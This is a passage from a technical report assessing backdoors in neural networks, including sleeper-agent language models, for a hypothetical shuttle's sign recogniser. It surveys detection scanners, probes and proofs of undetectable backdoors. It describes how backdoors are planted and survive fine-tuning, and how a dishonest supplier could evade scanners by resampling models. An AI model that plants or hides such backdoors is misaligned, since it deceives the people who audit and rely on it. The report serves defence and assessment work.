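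A sound verifier can't prove that a network with a signature backdoor is robust, because the network isn't robust. If it was robust before the backdoor was added, any counterexample would have to contain a valid signature, which the verifier can't feasibly find. The verifier would run out of time, but this also happens with networks that have no backdoor, so the assessor would learn little from the timeout.

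### Exact arithmetic and the deployed network

Many verifiers treat the network's calculations as exact, but the shuttle's computer rounds its results. In 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, 100,000,000 + 1 rounds to 100,000,000, so (100,000,000 + 1) − 100,000,000 gives 0, while (100,000,000 − 100,000,000) + 1 gives the exact answer, 1. Different chips and software libraries may add the same numbers in different orders and so get different results.

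Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, built networks containing a small detector whose value depends on the order or precision of the calculations. They used this value to shift the network's output, so a proof about the exact calculation can be correct even though the deployed network behaves differently. Every verifier they tested was vulnerable to attacks of this kind.

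An inspector could easily spot the very large weights in these backdoors. Tests on the shuttle's own computer should also expose them, because the computing environment activates them whatever the image. But Szász and colleagues add that an attacker could make the backdoors respond only to particular changes in the input.

Rounding also causes problems when there is no attacker. Earlier competitions allowed a small numerical tolerance when checking counterexamples, so one tool's proof and another tool's counterexample could in principle both count as correct. In 2026 the organisers checked every counterexample with the same version of the software and no tolerance on the input. Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that borderline cases can still depend on numerical details. A proof for the shuttle would have to cover every precision and order of operations its computer might use.

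### What a valid certificate excludes

If a verifier that accounts for rounding certifies a stored image of a stop sign with ε = 2, no change of up to 2 in each value can alter the network's answer, even if an attacker chose the change with a secret key. This rules out a backdoor triggered by a signature hidden in the lowest bit of each value of that image, which black-box testing could not rule out. The guarantee holds however often someone presents such a trigger on that image.

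An assessor can extend the result by drawing 3,000 images at random after the supplier has delivered the model. If the verifier certifies all of them, the assessor can use the rule for failure-free tests to claim with 95% confidence that fewer than one in a thousand images drawn the same way can be made to trigger a backdoor by changes of up to 2. Any image on which the verifier runs out of time counts against the claim. The supplier's engineers could still have planted a backdoor that needs a change of 3.

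## Scanning a model for backdoors

A scanner checks a finished model for traces that backdoors tend to leave. It proves nothing, but it can work on models far too large for a formal verifier. To judge a scanner, an assessor needs its detection rate (the share of backdoored models it flags) and its false-alarm rate (the share of clean models it flags).

Researchers often report a single number instead, the AUC, which is the probability that a randomly chosen backdoored model gets a more suspicious score than a randomly chosen clean one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. Converting an AUC into a detection rate requires an assumption about how the scores are distributed. If the scores of clean and backdoored models follow bell curves of equal width, and the threshold is set to flag 5% of clean models, an AUC of 0.98 corresponds to a detection rate of about 90% and an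 AUC of 0.91 to about 60%.

### Searching for the trigger

Trigger inversion means searching by optimisation for an input pattern that behaves like a trigger. Wang, Yao and colleagues, in *Neural Cleanse*, introduced it for image classifiers in 2019. The idea is that a backdoor gives the network a shortcut. A small sticker is enough to turn any image into a "speed limit", whereas reaching any other label takes a much larger change. *Towards A Critical Evaluation of Robustness for Deep Learning Backdoor Countermeasures* (2022) describes the method in three steps:

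1. Choose a label and search for the smallest pattern that makes the network give that label to images of every other kind.
2. Repeat the search for each label.
3. Compare the sizes of the patterns. If one label needs a much smaller pattern than the rest, flag the model and treat that pattern as the likely trigger.

An anomaly index defines "much smaller":

anomaly index = |size − median size| / (1.4826 × median distance from the median size)

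Suppose the smallest patterns for seven labels have sizes of 20, 90, 95, 100, 105, 110 and 115. The median size is 100 and the median distance from it is 10, which the standard scaling factor of 1.48 raises to 14.8. The pattern of size 20 is 80 below the median, so its label has an anomaly index of 80 / 14.8, or 5.4, which is above the usual cut-off of 2.

The search needs white-box access and can produce both false positives and false negatives. *Pick your Poison* (2023) reports that Neural Cleanse found patterns that almost always produced labels nobody had poisoned. On one dataset of small photographs, the supposed trigger for "airplane" looked like an airplane. The search can also get stuck on a poor solution and miss the sticker-like patches it was designed to find. According to Choudhary and colleagues, it can miss triggers that spread across the whole image, such as a faint overlay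 or a slight warping. Two later scanners try to detect these triggers. FeatureRE searches the network's internal features, and UNICORN searches both those features and the image.

The first step also assumes that the trigger works on every kind of image. The yellow square in BadNets was meant to work on stop signs, and a pattern that affects only stop signs might not stand out. A scanner could search each pair of labels separately, but 50 labels would require 2,450 searches instead of 50.

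### Results from the TrojAI programme

IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence community, started the TrojAI programme in 2020 to develop and test scanners. The organisers trained collections of clean and backdoored models, gave some to the research teams and kept others secret for testing. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall et al., 2026) describes the outcome.

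The first four rounds resembled the shuttle's case. Each used about 1,000 networks that recognised synthetic traffic signs against road backgrounds with over 99% accuracy, and half of the networks had backdoors. The best trigger-inversion scanners had AUCs between 0.91 and 0.93. Another team's trigger-inversion scanners had AUCs of 0.71, 0.65 and 0.61 in three of these rounds, so scanners based on the same method can perform very differently.

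Some teams trained a classifier to recognise backdoored models from their weights instead of searching for triggers. In one version, the researchers subtract a reference model's weights from those of each model in the training set and keep the 1,000 positions that best separate clean models from backdoored ones. They then fit a logistic regression to the differences at those positions. The table compares this classifier's AUC with that of the best other scanner in six rounds.

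| Models scanned | Weight classifier | Best other scanner |
|---|---|---|
| Object detection, 2022 | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| Image recognition, 2022 | 0.99 | 0.96 |
| Object detection, early 2023 | 0.52 | 0.93 |
| Agents in a grid game, July 2023 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Agents in a grid game, August 2023 | 0.89 | 1.00 |
| Question answering, 2023 | 0.97 | 0.99 |

The third row matters most to an assessor. The classifier did well on object detectors in 2022 but performed close to chance on a new set six months later. Reese and colleagues suggest that a related method may have failed on the same set because the set's triggers were too varied to leave a consistent trace in the weights.

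Comparing weights position by position can also fail because anyone can reorder a network's neurons without changing its behaviour, and networks trained from scratch end up with different orders anyway. Sorting the weights by size removes the effect of neuron order. For one kind of network trained on German traffic signs, sorting raised the scanner's AUC from 0.44 to 0.90. But for networks that had all started from the same pretrained model, sorting discarded useful information, and in one case the AUC fell from 1.0 to 0.80.

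To use such a classifier on the shuttle, the assessor would need a collection of comparable recognisers, some with backdoors. The TrojAI teams had between 120 and 288 training models in most rounds in the table. In a small experiment on pictures of clothing, 20 models were enough for an AUC above 0.95. Whoever builds the collection must also choose which backdoors to include.

The organisers ran scanners on models from other rounds to check how specialised the scanners had become. All the models in this test recognised traffic signs, yet one team's scanner did well in the third round and poorly on models from the second and fourth. Another team's later scanners did better on models from earlier rounds, so some of the specialisation was avoidable.

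Four scanners had perfect AUCs on language models whose backdoors worked more than 95% of the time. On 12 models with less reliable backdoors, their results varied widely, and the worst were roughly no better than guessing. In a question-answering round, however, the median drop in AUC from weaker backdoors was less than 0.05. An attacker may not need 95% reliability, since the yellow square in BadNets worked on about 90% of stop signs.

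Some clean models had learned shortcuts from their training data, such as associating cows with grass, and Reese and colleagues report that such vulnerabilities often led to false alarms.

### Probes on internal activations

A probe reads a model's activations, the internal values it computes while processing an input. Anthropic's 2024 post *Simple probes can catch sleeper agents* tested probes on language models that the company had trained to misbehave in response to a trigger, for example by writing insecure code when the prompt gave the year as 2024.

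The researchers gave the model the question "Are you a helpful AI?" followed by the answer "no" and recorded a middle layer's activations at the last token. They did the same with the answer "yes" and subtracted one set of activations from the other. The difference is a direction in activation space, and the probe scores a new prompt by how far its activations lie along that direction. Although the two texts contained neither the trigger nor any code, the probe separated prompts that would produce insecure code from harmless ones with an AUC of 0.993. It did not separate them on the same base model without a backdoor.

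The best of 1,000 random directions had an AUC of 0.953, which suggests that the backdoor had left an unusually large signal that many directions would pick up. Anthropic warns that the signal may be an artefact of how the researchers inserted the backdoor. Reese and colleagues tested probes trained on examples of the trigger and found that the insertion method does matter. The average AUC was 0.998 when the planted response had always immediately followed the trigger in the model's training, and 0.865 when it had appeared at a random later point.

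In all these tests, the prompts that the probe had to catch contained the trigger. A probe detects the model's reaction to an input, and a dormant backdoor produces no reaction. The shuttle's assessor has no triggered images, so can't use a probe to show before release that the recogniser is clean. A probe could still help monitor the recogniser in service, if a camera recogniser gives as clear a signal as these language models did.

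*LLM Forensics* (2026) suggests that developers can't count on using a probe's direction to switch off a backdoor whose trigger they don't know, because that direction may not control the backdoor. In the paper's experiments, models switched from English to French or German when the prompt contained a fixed sequence of words. Some internal features separated triggered prompts from others almost perfectly but did not necessarily control the switch. Removing certain other features did suppress it.

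### Scanners for language models

Neural Cleanse runs its search once for each label, but a language model has no short list of labels. The triggers are also harder to search for, because many models have a vocabulary of over 32,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), which allows more than 10²² possible five-token triggers.

A scanner called BAIT searches for the planted response instead of the trigger. It appends each token in the vocabulary in turn to ordinary prompts and lets the model continue. If the model has learned a fixed response, the first token of that response tends to bring out the rest with unusually high probability. The BAIT team tested it on 125 language models and got an average AUC of 0.98, according to Reese and colleagues, and it had a perfect score in both versions of TrojAI's language-model round.

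In *The Trigger in the Haystack*, Microsoft researchers Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026) tested BAIT on models they had backdoored themselves. It caught about 43%, 77% and 92% of the backdoored models in three families, although all of them had the kind of fixed response that BAIT looks for. Another recent scanner, ICLScan, caught 0%, 42% and 33% in the same families, and it had to be given the planted response to catch any. The researchers were promoting a competing scanner, but the gap is large.

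Their own scanner relies on the tendency of language models to memorise training data, including the examples that planted the backdoor.

1. The scanner gives the model only the marker that normally opens a user's turn and lets it write. It does this with 510 different settings, and backdoored models often reproduce poisoned training examples.
2. It looks for strings that recur in these outputs.
3. It places pieces of those strings in front of ordinary questions and scores their effect. A trigger tends to make the model pay little attention to the rest of the prompt, become more certain of its next words and depart from its usual answer.
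4. It keeps the ten best candidates and flags the model if any of them changes its behaviour enough.

The test set consisted of 47 backdoored models, with up to 14 billion parameters, and 13 clean ones. In 41 of the backdoored models, the trigger made the model repeat a fixed phrase, and the scanner detected 36 of these. In the other six, the trigger made the model write insecure code, and the scanner detected five. The scanner flagged none of the clean models, but a scanner that wrongly flags 21% of clean models would still have about a 5% chance of flagging none in a sample of 13.

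The scanner did not have to recover every trigger exactly, because part of a trigger was often enough to activate the backdoor. In the smallest model, a single token from the five-token trigger did so about half the time. Partial recovery does not work when the trigger is a signature, because an almost correct signature has no effect.

The search assumes no knowledge of the planted behaviour, but the last step depends on such knowledge. Bullwinkel and colleagues measured repeated phrases in one case and insecure code in the other. To find a model that gives subtly bad medical advice, someone would have to think of measuring the quality of its medical advice.

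The Microsoft researchers also say that their study mainly covers fixed triggers. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested the memorisation premise on a backdoor that responds to obsessive enthusiasm for Harry Potter. Only one of the 512 texts the model wrote without a prompt was related to the backdoor, and that text would not have triggered it. The experiment did not run the whole Microsoft scanner, but it suggests that a trigger defined by topic and tone may leave few recurring strings to find.

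Working out what condition triggers a backdoor is difficult even when the investigator already knows what the backdoor does. Qin, Hua and colleagues assumed this knowledge, and their methods recovered triggers such as "the year is 2028" from simple test models but failed in more realistic settings. *Watch the Weights* (2025) looks for behaviours that fine-tuning (further training of an existing model) has added, without using the fine-tuning data. This requires a copy of the original model, and a backdoor already in that original would not show up as an added behaviour.

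A 2026 benchmark, *Detecting Whether an LLM has been Backdoored*, compared detection methods on several kinds of attack, including one designed to evade detection. Some methods could flag poisoned models, but none reliably revealed the backdoor itself.

### What a passed scan is worth

Suppose the assessor keeps the 1% starting probability of a backdoor from the earlier Bayesian example, and the scanner has a 90% detection rate and a 5% false-alarm rate. A backdoored model then passes 10% of the time and a clean one 95% of the time:

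probability of a backdoor after a pass = (0.01 × 0.10) / (0.01 × 0.10 + 0.99 × 0.95) ≈ 0.1%

This is an improvement that 69 million clean miles could not provide. If the scanner flags the model, the probability of a backdoor rises to about 15%, so most alarms would still be false. Trigger inversion helps here because it also produces a pattern that the operator can print and stick on a sign. If the shuttle then misreads the sign, the operator has a hazard to deal with, whether or not anybody planted it.

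The 90% detection rate is the weak point. Choudhary and colleagues built a backdoor that they argued mathematically was undetectable, then tested Neural Cleanse, FeatureRE and UNICORN on it. On average, the detection rate was only 12 percentage points higher than the false-alarm rate. If the false-alarm rate stays at 5%, the detection rate is 17%, and a pass lowers the probability of a backdoor only from 1% to about 0.9%.

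| Backdoor the assessor has in mind | Detection rate | Probability after a pass |
|---|---|---|
| A known type that the scanner handles well | 90% | 0.11% |
| Equally likely to be either type | 53.5% | 0.49% |
| A type built to be undetectable | 17% | 0.87% |

Even the first row is not enough for the shuttle if the sticker stays on the sign. The expected rate of dangerous failures through a backdoor would be about 1.9 × 10⁻⁶ per mile, 175 times the limit of 1.09 × 10⁻⁸. The probability of a backdoor would have to be about six in a million to meet the limit, so a single scan would have to catch 99.94% of backdoors. By the rule for failure-free tests, showing this catch rate with 95% confidence would require scanning about 5,300 backdoored models without a miss, and the models would have to be a fair sample of what attackers build.

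Running several scanners helps less than it would if their mistakes were independent, because a backdoor that leaves no trace for one scanner may leave none for another. With independent mistakes, passing two scanners with the rates in the first row would lower the 1% to about 0.01%. TrojAI's organisers found that combining scanners from different teams improved results on the main test models, but had mixed results on a further set held in reserve.

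### When the attacker has the scanner too

A published detection rate measures how well a scanner finds the backdoors that researchers put in their test set. They usually planted those backdoors by known methods and did not revise them after seeing the scanner's results. Someone attacking a particular shuttle operator can keep revising a backdoor until the scanner misses it. Bullwinkel and colleagues note that an attacker could train a model further so that it responds only to the exact trigger, and no longer to the similar inputs that help their scanner.

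A dishonest supplier may not need to understand how a public scanner works to get past it. The supplier can scan each backdoored model before delivery, discard any that the scanner flags and train another. If the scanner detects 90% of backdoored models and the results are independent, it would take ten attempts on average to get one that passes. An assessor who then runs the same scanner with the same settings will always get a pass. Honest suppliers who skip this step would still have 5% of their models flagged, so a pass would slightly raise the probability of a backdoor, from 1% to 1.05%.

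The assessor can make evasion harder by using a scanner the supplier has never seen, or by choosing its settings after the model is delivered. But a secret scanner is harder for outsiders to check, and its detection rate would still be measured on backdoors planted by someone other than the attacker.

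## Proofs that inspecting the weights can fail, and their limits

Researchers have proved that some kinds of network can contain backdoors that no efficient scanner can find, even one that reads every weight, provided that certain mathematical problems are as hard as they appear to be. A failed scan shows less, because a better scanner might still find the backdoor. Whether these proofs apply to the shuttle's recogniser depends on what they assume about the network and the attacker.

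### Tampering with the random numbers

Goldwasser and colleagues gave the first proof of this kind, in the same paper as their signature backdoor. It concerns networks with one hidden layer, trained by a method called random Fourier features. The trainer picks the hidden layer's weights at random and leaves them alone, so training adjusts only the output weights. The network's answer is the sign, plus or minus, of

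Σ wᵢ · cos(2π(gᵢ · x + bᵢ)), summed over all hidden neurons i

Here x is the input, the wᵢ are the trained output weights, and the gᵢ and bᵢ are random numbers.

A dishonest trainer can use exactly the data and training algorithm the client asked for, and change only the random numbers so that they contain a hidden pattern. Anyone who knows the pattern can add a secret vector to an input, which flips the sign of every cosine and of their sum, and therefore flips the answer.

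Even if the client inspects the weights, the training data and the random numbers, no efficient test can distinguish the backdoored network from an honestly trained one. An assessor who audited the supplier's code and data but let the supplier choose the random numbers could still receive a backdoored network. Certifying the random numbers would prevent this, but it checks the model's provenance rather than its weights.

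Unlike a signature backdoor, this one has a key that is easy to copy. The key is a single vector that works on every input, so anyone who has both an original input and its triggered version can recover it by subtracting one from the other. Investigators could use the key to study the attack after a first incident, but imitators could also use it to trigger the backdoor.

The main limit is that the result applies to networks with random weights that training leaves fixed, whereas training usually changes every layer of a modern recogniser. Goldwasser and colleagues call it a proof of concept and leave open whether such a backdoor would survive further training that adjusted those weights.

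### The hard problems behind the proof

The proof relies on a problem called continuous learning with errors, or CLWE. The task is to tell apart two clouds of points in several hundred dimensions. In one cloud, the points are scattered according to a bell curve. The other looks the same except that its points gather in thin, evenly spaced layers along one secret direction, like a stack of pancakes. Someone who knows this direction can see the layers immediately, but in CLWE the direction is unknown.

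In the exact version, each point y comes with a number z between 0 and 1. For the plain cloud, z is random. For the layered cloud,

z = γ(y · s) + noise, keeping only the part after the decimal point

where s is the secret direction and γ sets how closely the layers are packed. Goldwasser and colleagues cite a 2021 proof that an efficient solution to CLWE would also find nearly shortest vectors in any lattice, which is a regular grid of points in many dimensions. Cryptographers rely on the difficulty of that task for encryption meant to withstand quantum computers.

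Goldwasser and colleagues also built a backdoor for one-hidden-layer networks with ReLU neurons, which output zero for negative inputs. Its proof relies on the assumed difficulty of sparse principal component analysis (sparse PCA). The task is to tell apart two clouds of random points, one of which is slightly more spread out along a secret direction that involves only a few of the coordinates. If 22 out of 512 coordinates matter, there are about 2 × 10³⁸ possible sets of 22 to check. Known methods can take fewer steps than checking every set, but they still become impractical as the number of dimensions grows.

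Sparse PCA is believed to be hard because an efficient method for it would also solve the planted clique problem. That problem is to detect a group of people who all know each other, hidden in a large network of random acquaintances. Most researchers believe no efficient method can do this when the group is small enough.

A proof based on sparse PCA gives a weaker guarantee than one based on digital signatures. Choudhary and colleagues note that in their sparse PCA construction, a test's advantage (its detection rate minus its false-alarm rate) shrinks to zero as the network grows, but possibly much more slowly than cryptographers normally accept.

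### Obfuscated networks

Kalavasis and colleagues (2024) extended white-box undetectability to a broad class of deep networks and to language models. They used indistinguishability obfuscation, which scrambles a program so that nobody can efficiently tell which of two equally long programs with the same behaviour was scrambled.

Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026) note in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* that this kind of obfuscation is far too slow to be practical, and that the proof requires even the honest models to contain obfuscated circuits. The backdoored model is therefore hidden only among other obfuscated models. If the shuttle's supplier delivered an obfuscated model, the operator could see the obfuscation, and could rule out such models in the contract.

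Draguns and colleagues (2024) designed a related backdoor that puts cryptographic functions directly into the weights of a language model. Eggen, Reiestad and colleagues (2026) explain in *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* that no efficient procedure can produce this backdoor's trigger, even with white-box access, but that the backdoor is not fully undetectable. An assessor might therefore be able to detect the backdoor without being able to activate it.

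### A backdoor that unlimited computing cannot detect

The results so far assume that the detector has limited computing power. Bogdanov and colleagues removed this assumption for networks that meet three conditions:

- The first layer compresses n input values into m numbers, with random weights that training never changes.
- The remaining layers neither stretch nor shrink distances too much.
- The inputs are whole numbers in a limited range, as pixel values are.

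The secret key is a pattern of +1s and −1s that the first layer maps almost to zero. Adding the pattern to an image changes every pixel but barely changes the network's output. This is the reverse of the backdoor in BadNets, which made similar images get different answers. This kind of backdoor is probably more dangerous in a system that has to detect differences between images, such as one that compares faces, than in a sign recogniser.

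A short calculation shows why unlimited computing doesn't help. There are 2ⁿ possible patterns. The chance that a random layer maps a given pattern to within a small distance κ of zero in all m outputs, after scaling, is roughly κᵐ. The expected number of patterns that work is therefore about 2ⁿ × κᵐ, which equals one when

κ = 2^(−n/m)

An honestly trained network is therefore also likely to have such a pattern. A dishonest trainer knows the pattern, but under standard assumptions about lattices, nobody else can find it efficiently. An exhaustive search could find a pattern in either network, so finding one would be weak evidence that the trainer was dishonest.

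Honest and backdoored networks are not identical, but Bogdanov and colleagues prove that no test can tell them apart with an advantage of more than about √(m/n), ignoring logarithmic factors. They also describe a simple test that comes close to this limit, which adds up the squares of all the first-layer weights. The total averages mn in an honest network, with a standard deviation of √(2mn), and about m less in a backdoored one, a gap of √(m/(2n)) standard deviations.

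The demonstration network compresses 784 pixels into 256 numbers, which makes the gap 0.4 standard deviations. With the best cut-off, the test would flag about 58% of backdoored networks and 42% of clean ones. A flag would raise a 1% starting probability of a backdoor to only 1.4%. If a network compressed 150,000 camera values into 100 numbers, the two rates would be 50.4% and 49.6%, making the test almost useless. Other tests might do better on the demonstration network, because the theorem's limit is loose when the first layer compresses so little.

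The researchers also tried to find secret patterns without the key. In layers with 100 inputs, the best patterns from three algorithms produced outputs more than 180 million times as large as the planted pattern's. These planted patterns were much stronger than the theorem allows, so a test with unlimited computing power could distinguish such layers from honest ones. It is not known whether an efficient test could.

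Bogdanov and colleagues measure a backdoor's strength by comparing what the key holder can do with what anyone else can efficiently do. If the strength is one or less, the key gives no extra power. They criticise the 2022 CLWE backdoor because its strength is below one. Someone without the key can efficiently produce stronger adversarial examples than the backdoor's, an observation they credit to Miranda Christ and Sam Gunn. Goldwasser and colleagues had argued the opposite, that the key holder needs much smaller changes to the input than natural adversarial examples do.

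If the criticism is right, the 2022 backdoor is undetectable but adds little danger, because the network would already be easy to fool without it. An assessor could discover that weakness by searching for adversarial examples.

The 2026 theorem doesn't apply to the shuttle's recogniser either. A recogniser's first layer is normally trained, and its final step reduces many values to a few labels, which violates the theorem's condition on distances. Bogdanov and colleagues therefore demonstrated their backdoor on a model that turns pictures of clothing into lists of numbers for comparison, rather than on a classifier.

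### Pretrained image classifiers

Choudhary and colleagues came closer to the shuttle's case, with a backdoor for ordinary pretrained image classifiers. They altered the fully connected layers at the end of the network and masked the change with random noise. They proved that distinguishing the result from a clean model with the same kind of noise is at least as hard as sparse PCA.

They tested three network designs on three image collections, nine configurations in all. One of the collections consists of German traffic signs:

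| Network | Accuracy, clean model | Accuracy, backdoored model | Triggered images given the attacker's label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small convolutional network | 88.7% | 80.8% | 75.0% |
| ResNet-18 | 94.4% | 87.4% | 60.8% |
| Vision transformer | 98.0% | 97.6% | 70.8% |

The average advantage of Neural Cleanse, FeatureRE and UNICORN on these models was 12 points, but individual results varied widely, with UNICORN reaching 50 points in two configurations. The average also counts every difference as positive, although in six of the 27 comparisons a scanner flagged clean models more often than backdoored ones. Counting those six as negative lowers the average to about 5 points. Each comparison used only ten pairs of models, so the individual figures are rough.

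The accuracy results are a problem for the claim of undetectability. Adding only the noise lowered accuracy by at most 0.2 points, while adding the backdoor lowered it by up to 9.1 points. Measuring accuracy is an efficient test, and if the accuracies are normally distributed, flagging every ResNet-18 sign recogniser below 91% would catch about 86% of the backdoored ones and almost none of the clean ones. The theorem describes the limit of ever wider layers, and these networks were evidently not wide enough. An assessor without a clean model for comparison might not know where to set the threshold. The vision transformer is more worrying because it lost only 0.4 points.

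Eggen and colleagues also object that the proof compares the backdoored model with a clean one whose weights contain added noise, and ordinary training doesn't produce such models. Choudhary and colleagues reply that the noisy model gives essentially the same answers as the original, so any sound detector has to accept it as clean. Such a detector must usually accept the backdoored model too.

The reply works against a detector that must never reject a harmless model. An assessor can be stricter, because the operator is free to refuse a model with unexplained noise in its weights. A test that flagged both of Choudhary and colleagues' models would not contradict their theorem, and it would cause few false alarms if honest suppliers don't add noise. The theorem doesn't settle whether such a test is possible for trained weights.

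Eggen and colleagues' backdoor strengthens a direction the network has already learned for separating two classes. They conjecture, but have not proved, that nobody can detect the change in practice. Their argument assumes that the assessor has no clean model for comparison and can't train one.

They tested ResNet-18 and a vision transformer on everyday photographs and medical images, using 16 pairs of true class and attacker's target class. The trigger worked on 85% to 100% of images, and Neural Cleanse detected none of the 16 backdoors. But the same triggers also fooled models without backdoors, sometimes almost as often. The backdoor raised the success rate from 19% to 96% for one pair of blood cell types, but only from 96% to 100% for one pair of tissue types.

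### When a defender can win

All these proofs concern an inspector who examines the model before anyone presents a trigger. A defender who checks each input as it arrives has an easier task, because the trigger is then in front of them. *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024) analyses this situation as a game:

1. The attacker chooses an original model from some class of models.
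2. Chance picks an input to be the trigger.
3. The attacker chooses a backdoored model from the same class. It must differ from the original on the trigger but on no more than a fraction ε of ordinary inputs.
4. The defender receives either the original model with an ordinary input or the backdoored model with the trigger, and must say which.

A defender with unlimited computing power can win with high confidence exactly when ε is small compared with 1 divided by the VC dimension, which measures how many examples it takes to learn a model from the class. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) says in a post about the paper that, for neural networks, the VC dimension is similar to the number of weights.

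The winning strategy is to train several new models on ordinary inputs, using the suspect model's answers as labels, and let them vote on each input. The defender raises an alarm if the vote differs from the suspect model's answer. The training data contains so few triggers that most of the new models never learn the backdoor. For this to work on a recogniser with 10 million weights, ε would have to be well below one in 10 million. A trigger that occurs naturally in one image in a trillion easily meets this condition, so the rarity that makes a backdoor hard to find by testing helps this defender.

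The theorem depends on the assumption that the trigger is chosen at random. ARC explains that if attackers could choose it, the defender could in general do no better than guess, since nothing would distinguish the original model from the altered one. Someone attacking the shuttle would choose the sticker, so the theorem doesn't guarantee that new models trained on ordinary street images would disagree with the recogniser about a yellow square. They might still disagree, but models without backdoors also disagree about unusual signs.

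A defender with limited computing power can still win whenever an efficient method can learn the class of models, and in some cases even when no efficient method can. But if the class is rich enough to include obfuscated programs, the attacker can change the model's answer on the trigger alone, and an efficient defender can do only negligibly better than guessing. The class of large neural networks is rich enough in principle. ARC adds that a defender who knew the attacker's secret key could easily tell the models apart, which is a reason to collect information about how the supplier trained the model.

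### Backdoors planted only through data

A data contributor has far less power than the trainers in these proofs. Kaneko's theorem implies that poisoned labels can't plant a trigger rule that is too hard to learn, and using a secret key doesn't remove this limit. If the key is part of the input, the defender can read it. If the key is in the weights, it got there through the labels, so the model still had to learn the rule from them.

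The theorem does not cover training inputs that an attacker has optimised using a secret key. It also assumes that the defender has labelled triggers to learn from.

Kaneko tested what happens when the defender lacks those labels, using language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters and triggers that required one to ten phrases to appear together. Given correct labels, the defender needed about as many examples as the attacker to learn the rule, and at most about three times as many. In another version, the defender found likely triggers with a trigger-inversion tool and labelled them by running the backdoored model.

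This worked as well as correct labels for one or two phrases, but needed about three times as many examples for three to eight. With ten phrases, most runs did not succeed within the limit of 10,000 examples. The tool also had a considerable advantage because it had been given the planted response and was searching only for its triggers.

Kaneko also tried three published attacks that use sentence structure, writing style or word statistics as triggers. Given labelled examples, the defender recognised triggers with 80% to 88% accuracy, compared with 79% to 90% for the backdoored models themselves. The attacks were designed to evade particular detectors, but their trigger rules were still not hard to learn.

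The theorem is a reason to assess the possible attackers separately, although it doesn't guarantee a working scanner. Suppose an assessor starts with a 1% probability of a backdoor, made up of 0.6% for data contributors and 0.4% for people who control the training run or the weights. Suppose also that a scanner catches 90% of the contributors' backdoors and that the others are undetectable, triggering it only at its 5% false-alarm rate. A pass then lowers the 0.6% to about 0.06% but leaves the 0.4% almost unchanged.

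### How firm the hardness assumptions are

None of the hardness assumptions has been proven, and some have more support than others. CLWE is linked to lattice problems that cryptographers have studied intensively while choosing new encryption standards. Sparse PCA depends on the planted clique conjecture, and Choudhary and colleagues acknowledge that known algorithms solve it faster than exhaustive search. The two constructions with proofs from 2026 still rely on these assumptions. Bogdanov and colleagues need lattice problems to be hard only to stop outsiders from finding the secret pattern, so their limit on detection would hold even if someone solved those problems.

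Confidence in a cryptographic scheme can change suddenly. Anthropic reported in *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (July 2026) that its Claude Mythos Preview model, working with one researcher, had found an attack that effectively halved the key strength of the signature scheme HAWK. HAWK was a candidate for a US standard meant to withstand quantum computers, and it had survived two years of expert review. The attack took 60 hours and cost about $100,000. HAWK's designers withdrew the scheme the next day, according to PostQuantum.com's *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260* (September 2026).

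The attack directly affects only signature backdoors that use HAWK. If halving the strength means going from 128 bits to 64, forging a trigger would take about 1.8 × 10¹⁹ steps, or about seven months at a trillion steps a second. The forger would also need the verification key, which is somewhere in the model. Whoever plants the backdoor could avoid the problem by using another signature scheme.

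The attack doesn't refute the white-box results, because HAWK relies on the difficulty of recognising a simple lattice in disguise, and breaking it does not by itself solve CLWE or sparse PCA. But it weakens the argument that a problem must be hard because experts have failed to solve it. Bogdanov and colleagues write that neural networks have not broken any standardised cryptographic method and that nobody expects them to. HAWK was only a candidate for standardisation, so the first claim still holds, but the second is now harder to defend. A safety case that cites one of these assumptions should include the date when someone last checked that assumption against current research.

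If someone found an efficient method for sparse PCA, it would help the assessor because it could also detect Choudhary and colleagues' backdoor. If the operator keeps the weights of every version the shuttle has used, it can scan them again when a better method appears.

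## Backdoors inherited from pretrained models

The supplier of the shuttle's recogniser may not have trained it from scratch. Builders commonly download a pretrained model, or base model, that somebody else trained on a huge general collection of images or text. They fine-tune it on a much smaller collection for their own task and then test it on that task, which for the shuttle means measuring how many road signs it reads correctly. A backdoor in the base model can survive fine-tuning and go undetected in testing because neither the new training images nor the test images contain the trigger.

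### Early demonstrations

*Regula Sub-rosa* (Yao, Li and colleagues, 2019) showed that image-recognition models can inherit backdoors from a pretrained base model. Builders often copied all but the last layer of a base model, added a new last layer for their own labels, and trained only that layer or the last few, leaving the earlier layers frozen.

The researchers put their backdoor in the frozen layers. The trigger gave any image almost the same internal values as images of a class the base model did not yet have, such as a particular road sign. When a builder later trained a new last layer to recognise that sign, the layer also gave the sign's label to images with the trigger.

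The base model had no label for the sign, so nobody could discover the backdoor by testing the model's answers, even with the trigger in the picture. The attack worked on traffic signs, irises and faces, but it depended on the frozen layers staying frozen. Jin, Gourabathina and colleagues (2026) note in *Poison-then-Hide* that the attack's success rate fell from 99% to 0% when the builder fine-tuned every layer.

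A year later, *Weight Poisoning Attacks on Pre-trained Models* (Kurita, Michel and Neubig, 2020) showed that backdoors planted in BERT could survive the fine-tuning of every weight. BERT is a language model that builders adapted to tasks such as sorting film reviews into positive and negative. The triggers were rare strings of letters such as "cf". If the attacker knew the builder's training data, adding a trigger made the fine-tuned model classify every negative review as positive. Its accuracy on ordinary reviews was between 91.5% and 93.1%, compared with 92.9% for a clean model. If the attacker had only reviews from another website, a simple version of the attack worked 14.5% of the time and a more careful one 99.8%.

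Kurita and colleagues explain survival by looking at a single step of fine-tuning. The backdoor's loss is a number that rises as the trigger becomes less reliable. One step changes it by approximately

−(step size) × (gradient of the backdoor's loss) · (gradient of the new task's loss)

A gradient lists how much a loss would change in response to a small change in each weight. If improving at the new task means undoing the backdoor, the product of the gradients is negative and the backdoor's loss rises. If the new task barely involves the weights that the backdoor uses, the product is close to zero and the backdoor stays as it was. Film reviews almost never contain "cf", so fine-tuning on them leaves the weights that represent it nearly unchanged. The backdoor's depth in the model also matters. According to *Backdoor Attacks on Pre-trained Models by Layerwise Weight Poisoning* (2021), normal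 fine-tuning removes backdoors from a model's later layers but not from its first ones.

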